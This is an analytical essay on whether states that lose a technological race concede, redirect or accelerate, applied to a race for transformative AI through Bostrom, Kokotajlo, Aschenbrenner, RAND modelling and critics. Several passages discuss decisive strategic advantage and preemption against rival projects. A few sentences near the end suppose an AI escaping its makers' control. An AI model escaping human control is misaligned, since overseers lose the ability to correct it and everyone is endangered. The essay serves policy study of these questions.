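# How losing competitors behaved after a rival reached a landmark technological milestone

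## What counts as a milestone, and what counts as losing

Competing states often work towards the same technological result at the same time, and one gets there first. The others can then give up, put their money into something else, or try harder. What they did in past contests is relevant to how countries would respond if a rival built an artificial intelligence (AI) system powerful enough to change the world economy and the balance of military power. They might stop, or they might carry on until they had one too.

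Anyone who designs an AI agreement between countries has to assume something about how the loser of the race will behave. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical study of how countries might restrain AI development, places a leading country and a follower on a scale from 0, the point at which AI automates coding, to 1, the terminal milestone. In the baseline version, the dangerous period ends for both countries as soon as either one reaches 1, on the assumption that the winner then removes the danger on both sides, for example through a defensive intervention. In another version, the follower keeps going until it reaches 1 itself, and the danger from its programme lasts until then. A treaty that suits one version may fail in the other.

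Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, reported for the Associated Press that the United States and China "keep racing" to build stronger AI models. They quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who called the gap between the two countries' models "narrow and fragile". If the gap is still narrow when one country reaches the milestone, the other will have a working programme and will have to decide what to do with it.

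Economists' theory of such decisions is mostly about firms. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) traces it to models from the 1980s by Fudenberg and colleagues and by Harris and Vickers, in which competitors watch each other's progress and adjust. In these models, a firm that falls behind can become discouraged and cut its effort because it no longer expects to win, or it can leapfrog its rival and take the lead. Because theory allows for both outcomes, we need historical evidence to tell which is more common and when.

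### Milestones and trailing states

A milestone is a technological result that observers treat as marking who is ahead, such as the first atomic test or the first Moon landing. It evidently does not have to be much of a technical surprise. *Tech-Politik*, which draws on roundtables that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held with historians in 2019, argues that Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that in 1957 became the first to orbit the Earth, became a milestone largely because President Eisenhower's political opponents could use it against him. Both superpowers had already announced that they would launch a satellite, and the United States could have done so a year before the Soviet Union if Eisenhower had made it a priority. American security officials regretted the propaganda loss but did not think the Soviets had gained a decisive advantage.

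A trailing state is one that had a rival programme, or the means to start one, when another state reached the milestone first. A country with no rockets and no prospect of building any therefore did not lose the race to the Moon. "Losing" here means only that another state got there first. It does not imply that the loser was worse off, which is unclear in some of the cases.

With AI, it may be hard to tell when anyone has reached a milestone. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, published in May 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the atomic bomb was a clear marker because nobody could doubt that it had gone off and it changed the world at once. They expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks, to have neither feature. Their forecast of slow effects is open to dispute, but their point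 that AGI's arrival would be hard to observe has held up well. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, noted in 2026 that serious people had declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it a decade or more away. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an interviewer in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Toner advises dropping the term and naming the particular change one has in mind, such as AI that does all AI research by itself or AI that no longer needs people to supply it with energy and chips.

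Secrecy makes the date of a milestone even harder to determine. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, outsiders see what a firm's AI can do only after a delay, and a longer delay lets the firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond. The same should hold for states. A trailing state may respond to an AI milestone well after the leader reaches it, because it didn't know about it sooner, or before, because of a rumour.

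### Conceding, redirecting and accelerating

Conceding means ending the effort to match the milestone without starting a substitute aimed at the same rival. Redirecting means moving resources to a different goal or technology in the hope of offsetting or outshining the rival's result. Accelerating means spending more, or moving faster, to match or pass that result. When it is unclear whether a competitor conceded or redirected, the test is where the money went. A government that closes its rocket programme has conceded if it builds hospitals instead, but redirected if it builds submarines to threaten the same rival.

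A state can also do two of these at once. For example, after a rival tests a new kind of long-range missile, a country working on the same thing might call its own project a waste of money and publicly close the test site, while moving its best engineers to a secret laboratory and doubling their budget. Newspapers would report that the country had conceded when it had in fact accelerated. Historians often learn whether a concession was real only decades later, when archives open, and the archives for recent cases, especially AI, are still closed.

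The catch-up lag is the time between the first state's milestone and the second state's equivalent result. It is the easiest thing to measure in these cases, but it is easy to read too much into. A short lag can mean that the trailing state accelerated, or that its programme was nearly finished when its rival succeeded and simply continued. A state that concedes has no lag, so an average of known lags leaves out the states that stopped.

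### Transformative AI, superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and military power on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which in 2016 defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves so much to judgement, the organisation added a more detailed definition, which a system meets if it fits any of several descriptions. The system could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing another technology that drives such a transition. It could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages, at about the cost of hiring people. Or it could itself be the main driver of such a transition,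 as sufficiently advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

Muehlhauser complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had accustomed them to change on a much smaller scale. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death or either world war.

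Superintelligence is a narrower idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word common, defines it as an intellect far better than human minds in nearly every field of interest. An AI could be transformative without reaching that level, for instance by speeding up a few important sciences while remaining poor at much else. The US government also uses the word in a sense that has little to do with Bostrom's. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, described an executive order of September 2026 that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, and so would include a spam filter. An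 American official who speaks of winning the race for Super Intelligence may therefore be talking about AI in general.

Decisive strategic advantage is also Bostrom's term. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on his book, gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". This requires much more than being ahead, or even being able to do terrible damage. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage depends on one's situation, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also says that domination may require being safe from any present or future attack. This seems to imply that a trailing state can deny the leader a decisive advantage without catching up, provided it can still strike back.

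Grace's summary makes two further distinctions that matter for how losers would behave. First, it separates a capable technology from a powerful owner. AI systems could together outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if different parties controlled different copies. Second, it separates having a decisive advantage from using it. Bostrom thinks a fast enough takeoff could give the first project such an advantage, but he asks separately whether that project would go on to form what he calls a singleton, a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve the world's large coordination problems. A leader that declined to use its advantage would leave its rivals free to keep working.

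### Three traps in reading the cases

Four groups of cases are most relevant to this question: the space race, the atomic and hydrogen bombs, the supersonic airliner, and semiconductors. The space race had public milestones, and the losing side's reaction is well documented. The bombs come nearest to a technology that might have been decisive. In the supersonic airliner case, a trailing state gave up openly. Some leads in semiconductors have lasted, and AI runs on chips. None of these cases closely matches AI, but they may still be useful. The historian Michael Gordin argued at the CSIS roundtables that comparing today's rivalry with the early Soviet-American one is helpful precisely because the differences show what is distinctive about the present.

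A list of famous races will contain too many cases in which the trailing state accelerated and too few in which it quietly conceded, because a contest tends to become famous when the trailing state reacts strongly. When it barely reacted, there was no race to write about, and the case was forgotten. Even Sputnik's status as a milestone is due in large part to the American reaction.

There were also famous races in which only one side was competing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* describes the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and pushed for a rapid effort to catch up. A 1961 National Intelligence Estimate then put the Soviet force at four such missiles, against about forty American ones. The United States had sped up as if it were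 behind when it was ahead. The episode is worthless as evidence about real losers, but it is good evidence of how states behave when they believe they are losing, which matters because they have to act on what they believe.

**The lag depends on what counts as equal.** The hydrogen bomb is the standard example. The United States tested its first thermonuclear device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a fusion-based bomb nine months later, on 12 August 1953, and what Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Response* calls its first true hydrogen bomb on 22 November 1955. The lag is therefore either nine months or just over three years. The American case for the longer figure rests on the findings of a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe, which examined debris from the 1953 test. According to the Nuclear Museum, the panel concluded that fusion had supplied no more than a fifth of the bomb's power.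 The Soviets replied that the 1953 bomb was ready for use and a bomber could carry it, unlike the American device of 1952. If the milestone is a usable weapon, the Soviet Union arguably did not trail at all.

The Soviet bomb tested in 1953 was not a token effort. In *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, Wellerstein and Geist (2017) put its yield at almost half a megaton, about twenty times that of the Nagasaki bomb, and remarked that no other bomb design has been so disparaged. People who choose which result counts as equivalent to the rival's usually already know which answer they would like, so it helps to check which two results a quoted lag compares. This problem will be worse for AI, where people don't even agree on what the first milestone would be.

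**A state may stop for reasons unrelated to its rival.** Germany had a nuclear programme during the Second World War and never built a bomb, but it was not conceding to a rival that had reached the milestone first. Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, three years before anybody had tested a bomb. According to the Bulletin, his armaments chief Albert Speer and the physicists thought a weapon would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers elsewhere.

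Cost, war or a change of government can end a programme shortly after a rival's success, which makes it look as though the rival's success was the cause. Conversely, a government that says it stopped because of the cost may be telling the truth and still be conceding, since a rival's success can make the project less valuable, most obviously if its purpose was prestige. The question is whether the state would have stopped had the rival failed. Nobody can observe that directly, but the timing of the decision is a clue, as are any surviving minutes that show whether officials discussed the rival or the budget.

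## The view that the first transformative AI would be decisive

Some people think that once a rival built the first transformative AI, it would matter little whether a trailing state conceded, redirected its efforts or accelerated. They expect that the leader's AI would improve too quickly for the trailing state to catch up, and that the leader could stop that state from trying. The losers of earlier races usually had time to respond to a rival's success, but people who hold this view doubt that the loser of an AI race would. They disagree about how fast AI would have to improve, and about whether the advantage would be military or economic.

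### Bostrom on followers and speed

Nick Bostrom set out the best-known version of this view in a chapter of *Superintelligence* called "Decisive strategic advantage". He asks whether one project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. He thinks this depends largely on the speed of the takeoff, meaning the change from roughly human-level AI to AI far above that level. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish its takeoff before any other project starts one. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will have an overwhelming lead. For speeds in between, he thinks either outcome is possible.

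To judge how far apart two projects are likely to be, Bostrom looks at how long the second superpower took to match the first in six Cold War technologies. His rough counts are 49 months for the atomic bomb, 36 for the hydrogen bomb (the longer of two possible counts), 4 for satellite launch, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for the intercontinental missile, and 60 for the missile that carries several warheads to separate targets. A gap of a few months to a few years therefore seems normal even when both sides are trying hard. The Soviet Union still became a nuclear power after getting the atomic bomb four years late, but a country four years late for a takeoff that lasted a month would miss all of it.

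Lags between leaders and followers used to be much longer. China kept the secret of making silk for more than two thousand years. Bostrom thinks globalisation and surveillance may shorten lags further, but he doubts they will disappear, because some projects will always have better staff or better luck. A rival that has chosen the wrong approach may also need many months to switch, even if it can watch everything the leader does.

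Bostrom accepts that followers can usually copy the leader and that this helps them. The leader's success also shows others that the technology is possible, and may frighten them into trying to build it. But he doubts that this help keeps growing as the gap widens. A cyclist can shelter behind the rider in front, but loses that shelter by falling too far back. Similarly, a follower that is far behind may lack the hardware or understanding to use the leader's latest ideas. AI could also make secrets easier to keep, since an AI system has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe or hire.

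Even a takeoff that lasts a year could leave one project in control. Bostrom imagines a leader six months ahead of its rival. The leader's AI takes nine months to go from human level to what he calls the crossover, the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone working on it from outside. It becomes strongly superintelligent three months later, in month twelve. The rival, which started in month six, does not reach the crossover until month fifteen. Bostrom thinks the leader could use the three months in between to disable competing projects. This would be preemption, the use of force or sabotage to stop a rival from finishing its own programme.

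### How a lead in time becomes a lead in ability

A fixed lead in time gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. Suppose ability, however measured, doubles every *d* months, and the follower is always *L* months behind on the same curve. In those *L* months the leader's ability doubles *L/d* times, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L/d*). The table gives this factor for some invented numbers.

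| Lead (*L*) | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 months | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 12 months | 4 | 64 | 4,096 |

If AI ability doubles every six months, a country that is six months ahead has twice its rival's ability. If the doubling time then falls to two months and the lead stays at six months, the country has eight times its rival's ability.

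The doubling time might fall because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. While people do the research, the pace depends on how many of them there are and how fast they can think. Once AI does it, every improvement to the AI also improves the researcher. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, outside effort doubles a system's ability every 18 months up to the crossover, after which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the system is a thousand times more capable within 17.9 months of the crossover. The curve goes to infinity at 18 months, which is physically impossible, and Bostrom notes that the assumptions would fail before then.

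The leader reaches this point first, so its doubling time falls first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two countries each double their AI's ability every six months until AI takes over the research, and every two months afterwards. The follower is six months behind. When the leader's AI takes over, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2. In the next six months the leader doubles three times and the follower once, so the gap grows to a factor of 8. The follower's AI then takes over too, and the gap stays at 8 while both keep the same pace. If the follower's AI never took over the research, perhaps because the country lacked the chips, the gap would grow by a factor of 16 every year.

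Nobody knows how far the doubling time would fall. The estimates in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* imply that automating AI research would make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They also give a chance of about 60% that progress would then keep accelerating. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) puts the median time from an AI that can do all the coding of an AI company's best engineer to superintelligence at about one year, with wide margins of error. That is close to Bostrom's in-between example, where a lead of six months was enough.

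The formula has two weak points. It doesn't specify what "eight times the ability" would mean in a war, and it holds *L* constant while *d* falls.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if takeoff was gradual. He started from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought that at any time since that revolution began, a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he judged that the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. No country ever got thirty years ahead, but if progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years would be enough, and leads of that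 size are fairly common in technology. He put the chance that some project would gain such an advantage at 30% or more.

The leading project would also have to keep its lead through several years of takeoff. Kokotajlo thought it could do this by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's public ones. He expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying.

In January 2021 he withdrew this step. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that it contained a "big mistake" that none of his critics had caught. He had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time. He compared two projects that hoard all their ideas to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the gap in time stays the same. In practice, a leading project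 might make only a tenth of its new discoveries itself and get the rest from public research. He compared this to a strong wind that blows on both cars and provides most of their acceleration. The distance between them then grows slightly, while the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

With the cars alone, *L* stays fixed while *d* falls, so the gap in ability grows. The wind makes *L* fall too. If research everywhere becomes three times faster, a follower that needed six months to reach the leader's present level now needs two. The doubling time also falls from six months to two, so *L/d* is still 1 and the leader is still ahead by a factor of 2. A faster pace widens the gap only to the extent that followers don't speed up as much as the leader.

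Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century. He told a commenter that the corrected argument led to nearly the opposite conclusion. He still thought that faster progress shortens the lead a project needs, and that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research when a takeoff of several years began would probably gain a decisive advantage. He also reported that Christiano agreed that a major power, though not a company, could pull ahead and win a war easily. The correction seems to weaken the case for a small project taking over the world more than the case for a country that does much of the world's AI research, since such a country produces much of the progress itself.

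### Aschenbrenner's military argument

A lead in AI would still have to become a lead in weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that he expects superintelligence to amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers that could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition had no real advantage in numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of twenty or thirty years in guided weapons, stealth, sensors and other equipment. If a century of progress took ten years, a lead of two or three years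 would be equivalent, and he says that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. He thinks a few months might be enough in a very fast takeoff.

Unlike Iraq, a trailing state with nuclear weapons could still strike back. Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence would probably take that ability away. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage the warheads, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. None of this is obviously impossible, but nearly all of it would have to work the first time, because a handful of surviving warheads would deter most leaders. The leading state would also have to manufacture and deploy these systems. In 1991 the coalition's soldiers already had their superior equipment, whereas a country that had just built a superintelligence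 would at first lead only in design. Aschenbrenner accepts that many things may slow this down, but he expects automated factories to remove most of the delay, with economic growth in the tens of percent a year.

He does not think the United States is sure to lead. He wrote that security at American AI companies was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms, or a finished model, and start its own takeoff. So his claim is about whoever gets ahead and manages to keep others out. A trailing state that accepts this claim has a strong reason to accelerate before the milestone, because it believes it will have no chance to respond afterwards. He expects China to make an all-out effort once its leaders understand what is at stake, and he thinks a treaty would probably fail because each side would be too tempted to race ahead and too afraid that the other would.

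### RAND's economic model

Sytsma (2026), in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, examines whether economics alone could produce a decisive economic advantage, meaning an AI lead that widens by itself until rivals cannot close it. Sytsma models a leading bloc and a following bloc, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, its use across the economy, and the hardware available to run it. Better AI spreads faster, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. Better AI and wider use both raise income, and the leader spends some of the extra income on hardware, which lets it use still more AI. The follower copies the leader, which tends to close the gaps.

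The mathematics is simplest when hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has ended. Write *x* for the gap in the quality of AI and *z* for the gap in its use. Then:

- yearly change in *x* = λₓ*x* + β*z*
- yearly change in *z* = ρ*x* + λ_z*z*

Here β is how much use improves the AI, and ρ is how much improving the AI speeds up its spread. Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. A negative λ shrinks the gap, and a λₓ of −0.14 would halve the quality gap in about five years. A positive λₓ represents recursive self-improvement, because the better AI then pulls further ahead on its own. With λ_z negative, as Sytsma assumes, the gaps grow without limit whenever βρ is greater than λₓλ_z, which is always true if λₓ is positive.

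The lead can also grow when both gaps would close on their own. In a scenario that Sytsma calls the development flywheel, both λs are −0.2, which is rapid catching up, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The lead grows because βρ is 0.81 and λₓλ_z is 0.04. In the "scaling wall" scenario, βρ is 0.005 and λₓλ_z is 0.0625, so the follower catches up. A hardware shortage helps the follower at first by limiting how fast the leader can expand, but it can later protect the leader if the leader's higher income lets it buy new hardware faster than the follower can.

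Sytsma then ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values. The follower caught up in about 20% of them. The leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years in 39% to 62% of them, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. At that point, if the leader spent a tenth of its output on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending. About 96% of these extreme cases involved recursive self-improvement.

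These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose, so they should not be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs had recursive self-improvement built in. The values of β and ρ ranged from 0 to 1, and Sytsma says they have no empirical precedent. In these ranges, λₓλ_z can never exceed 0.108, while β and ρ at their midpoints multiply to 0.25, so most runs were bound to diverge. A gap that never closes can also be small. In the runs that diverged without reaching the hundredfold mark, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after twenty years. Sytsma also notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, many runaway gaps would settle at a large but finite size.

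The simulations are more useful for comparing a follower's options. Once the leader was five times richer, Sytsma let the follower restrict the leader's access to advanced chips and slow its expansion. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without recursive self-improvement, but in only about 12% of the runs with it. Weak measures taken early worked better than strong ones taken late.

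These results are about income. Sytsma doesn't claim that a richer bloc could coerce a poorer one, and leaves open whether economic dominance would lead to military dominance. North Korea's economy is far less than a hundredth the size of the American one, but its nuclear weapons still make an attack on it very dangerous. The model also has only two blocs, with no allies or third countries, and assumes that AI works reliably and can replace human labour completely.

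### Why past races might be a poor guide

In a shorter summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma begins by acknowledging that great technological leads have always eroded, including Britain's in machinery and America's in semiconductors. People who think AI would be different usually answer that an AI that does research would help build its successor, while earlier milestones did not speed up the leader's next discoveries. An atomic bomb cannot help design a better bomb, and the Moon landing did not make American engineers think faster.

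*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, argued for stricter limits on chip sales to China. Its author, Dario Amodei, runs Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies. Because AI can help make smarter AI, he wrote, a temporary lead might become "a durable advantage". He thought this depended on chips. If China could get millions of them, he expected both countries to have very powerful AI, and he thought China might then take the lead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that AI research required only a personal computer. If it instead takes millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, as Amodei estimated, a surprise winner is less likely and a leader can more easily see who its rivals are.

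The answer is only partly right about the past, because the Industrial Revolution also had feedback. Machine tools made better machine tools, and steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal. Britain industrialized first and tried to keep its machinery at home, but other countries caught up. Kokotajlo argues that this happened because spies had an entire economy to steal from and decades in which to do it, while a takeoff might happen inside one company over a few years. The view therefore depends on speed as well as feedback. Christiano made the same point in Katja Grace's reading group in 2014, agreeing that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage but otherwise seeing little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

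The United States did not use its atomic monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Bostrom thinks it held back partly because a nuclear war would have done enormous harm, and that a leader with a much larger advantage could avoid that harm. He argues that a country able to disarm every other country without killing anyone would find a first strike far more tempting.

### What would count against it

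If the view is right, the doubling time *d* should fall as AI takes over more of the research at the leading companies, and the followers' lag *L*, measured in months, should not fall as quickly. If *L* falls just as fast, the leader is no further ahead than before. Followers could keep up by stealing the leader's work, learning from published research, or using distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another to copy part of its ability cheaply. A short lag today does not settle whether the view is right, because the view allows for a short lag until the leader's progress takes off.

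The doubling time might also stop falling. New ideas could become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or experiments could need so much computing power that extra AI researchers have little to do. Forethought's estimates imply roughly a 40% chance that progress would not keep accelerating after the initial jump. If the pace rose once and then levelled off after leading companies automated most of their research, followers would have much more time to reach the same point.

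Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, doubts that even superintelligence would give the United States a monopoly. In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he wrote that Chinese developers were behind, but not by years, and would probably follow closely. He saw no reason why America would keep its advantage unless it was decisive at once, since America had not kept the atomic bomb to itself. This argument is not conclusive, because a rival only months behind could still have much weaker systems if AI ability doubled quickly enough. The argument would be much stronger if a rival matched a system that was already doing most of its developer's research, and did so before the leader had gained anything from it.

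Evidence about military capabilities could weaken the view even if the leader pulled far ahead in AI. Submarines might stay hard to find when the other side has much better AI, or new weapons might still take years to test and build. The trailing state could then still retaliate while it worked on catching up.

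## The view that milestones do not end a contest

Other people expect a trailing state to keep competing after a rival builds the first transformative AI, and eventually to catch up, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. They accept that a lead in AI would be worth having. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, think it would be much like a lead in any other industry in which countries compete, and doubt that the leader could make it permanent. If they are right, a government that neglects safety to be first is taking a large risk for an advantage that may soon disappear.

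### No finish line

The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan says that the United States must win the AI race just as it won the space race. The law professors Arbel and Tokson reply that the space race had an end point, planting a flag on the Moon, but military AI has none. Countries keep adding dangerous capabilities, and a country that is ahead this year may be behind the next. Arbel and Tokson see no end point in the market either, because the leading companies keep overtaking each other and many customers switch to whichever model is cheaper or more convenient.

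In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that electricity made Thomas Edison rich but did not change the balance of power, and that every developed country now has it. He says much the same about cars and computers. These examples take a very long view, since a country that had caught up with its enemy's technology by 1960 could still have lost a war to it in 1910. Alexander acknowledges that AI might tip the balance in a badly timed war.

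He also distinguishes technologies that a country either has or lacks from technologies that come in degrees. When the United States built stealth bombers, its rivals had slightly less stealthy planes, but when it built atomic bombs, they had only conventional ones. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, so a country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI rather than none.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a similar point with numbered levels of capability. A country with level 30 AI might well dominate one with level 15. But people who expect a single milestone to be decisive seem to assume that AI at some level would beat even AI one level below it, which is not obvious. In terms of the formula given earlier, a twofold lead might not win a war even if a thousandfold lead would.

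Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in a footnote to the same paper that a race needs a goal. Nobody talks about a race for GDP, and the only plausible goal they can find for an AI race is a decisive strategic advantage. This makes the finish line argument weaker than it looks, because someone who believes in a decisive advantage already has a finish line in mind and would have to be persuaded on other grounds that it doesn't exist.

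Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, accept that there is no finish line and conclude that the United States must always stay ahead. Unlike in a marathon, where it doesn't matter who led at the halfway point, a competitor in what they call an indefinite race can be attacked whenever it is behind. Their example is the naval race before the First World War. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship faster and more heavily armed than any other, and Germany responded by building its own. Neither country gained an irreversible lead, but Germany feared a British attack whenever its navy was the weaker one. Prasad and Welch worry that if China moved ahead in AI and expected the advantage to fade, its leaders might feel they had to attack Taiwan now or never.

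This is a good reply to the claim that a temporary lead has little value, but it does not show that racing makes a country safer, because a trailing state that expects to fall further behind has the same reason to attack early.

### The exception for self-improvement

Alexander admits that recursive self-improvement could produce a lasting lead, as do Arbel and Tokson. Alexander imagines going to sleep with China six months ahead and waking up to find that it has fusion power and starships. He calls this a real race with a real loser, but doubts that it will happen, because AI research needs so much computing power.

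Arbel and Tokson doubt that a milestone in AI would end the contest, because technologies usually bring diminishing returns and AI ability has tended to rise with the logarithm of the resources that go into it. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds one unit of ability, a country with a third of its rival's computing power would be about half a unit behind, however large both programmes became. They also expect hardware and electricity to limit progress eventually, and think China may have the advantage in supplying them.

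The logarithmic rule is less reassuring than it sounds, because half a unit could be the difference between an AI that can do research by itself and one that can't. The rule also describes the effect of putting more resources into a given method, whereas an AI that did research would look for better methods. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that such improvements might not be subject to the diminishing returns to data and computing power, and they treat the question as open.

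Arbel and Tokson add that competitors would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves, but this doesn't follow. In the earlier example of two countries six months apart, the gap stayed at a factor of 8 after the follower's AI took over its research. The follower would catch up only if the leader slowed down or the follower could copy what the leader had done.

Another answer to the self-improvement argument is that the leader might lose control of its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a system gives a country a decisive advantage only if the country can direct it, and that very fast progress leaves less time to make the system safe. Alexander thinks that a country whose AI improved enormously overnight would have no chance to fix one version before the next arrived. This is a serious reason not to race, but it is no reason to expect the contest to continue,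 because an AI that had escaped its makers' control would threaten the trailing state as well.

### What a first success tells rivals

Before anyone has built a new technology, a government has to guess whether it is possible. Suppose, as an invented example, that a project would cost 10 and success would be worth 30. A government that puts the chance of success at one in five expects to get back only 6, so it doesn't start. If a rival then succeeds, the government might raise its estimate to nine in ten. It would then expect to get back 27, well above the cost. A leader's success can therefore make a trailing state accelerate even if the value of the technology hasn't changed.

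In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern argues that the United States could cause the race it says it wants to avoid. He finds it highly plausible that America would reach AGI a year or two before China, since it is easy to win when only one side is racing. China's leaders would then see their mistake, declare a national emergency and start a crash programme. They would know that AGI was possible, know a good deal about how to build it, and believe they had to hurry.

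Arbel and Tokson give a recent example. OpenAI kept quiet about how it built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release in September 2024 showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Four months is so short that DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, in which case it learned less from o1 than the dates suggest.

The effect should be largest when rivals had seriously doubted that the technology would work. It would be small if they already expected it to work, and it would not occur if the leader kept its success secret. A company that used a powerful AI only for its own research might give its rivals little evidence that it had succeeded.

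Knowing that something can be built may also not help much in building it. Every government knows that extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips, can be built, but very few countries could build one. This fits Bostrom's doubt that a follower far behind can make much use of the leader's success.

### How knowledge leaks

AI companies have given away a great deal of their technology. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Meta released its Llama models for anyone to download, and DeepSeek built some of its own models on them. According to Arbel and Tokson, Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had achieved its results. Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they join a competitor, and rivals can use distillation, which means training a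 model on another model's outputs.

Theft may matter more if governments come to see AI as vital to their security. Soviet spies had access to the wartime atomic project even though it was a secret government programme, whereas private companies keep their AI models in data centres connected to networks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would stop the best-resourced states even if they made the theft a top priority. They report that people generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and they think a company is very unlikely to reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. A country that can steal the finished model doesn't need to repeat the research if its engineers know how to use it.

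Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads have lasted for decades, and name extreme ultraviolet lithography and stealth aircraft as the strongest examples. They attribute these leads to huge investment, industrial capacity and tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot easily write down. They think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, hiring and public access to the models.

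This seems right about ideas and trained models, but AI also needs chips, and the most advanced chips come from those same lithography machines. A country could learn every secret of its rival's best model and still run only a tenth as many copies. That would be a large disadvantage if, as Aschenbrenner expects, the advantage comes from an enormous number of automated researchers. Arbel and Tokson come close to accepting this when they say that policymakers may be right to seek a lasting lead in chip design, lithography, data centres and power generation.

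Leaks can also slow down. Google chose to publish the transformer, and a company or government that thought its lead was decisive would probably publish much less. A stolen model only matches what the leader had on the day of the theft, so the thief would fall behind again unless it could improve the model as quickly as the leader. AI might also help companies defend themselves against hackers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this last point, and say that none of their arguments about catching up is conclusive.

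### What the leader would do with its lead

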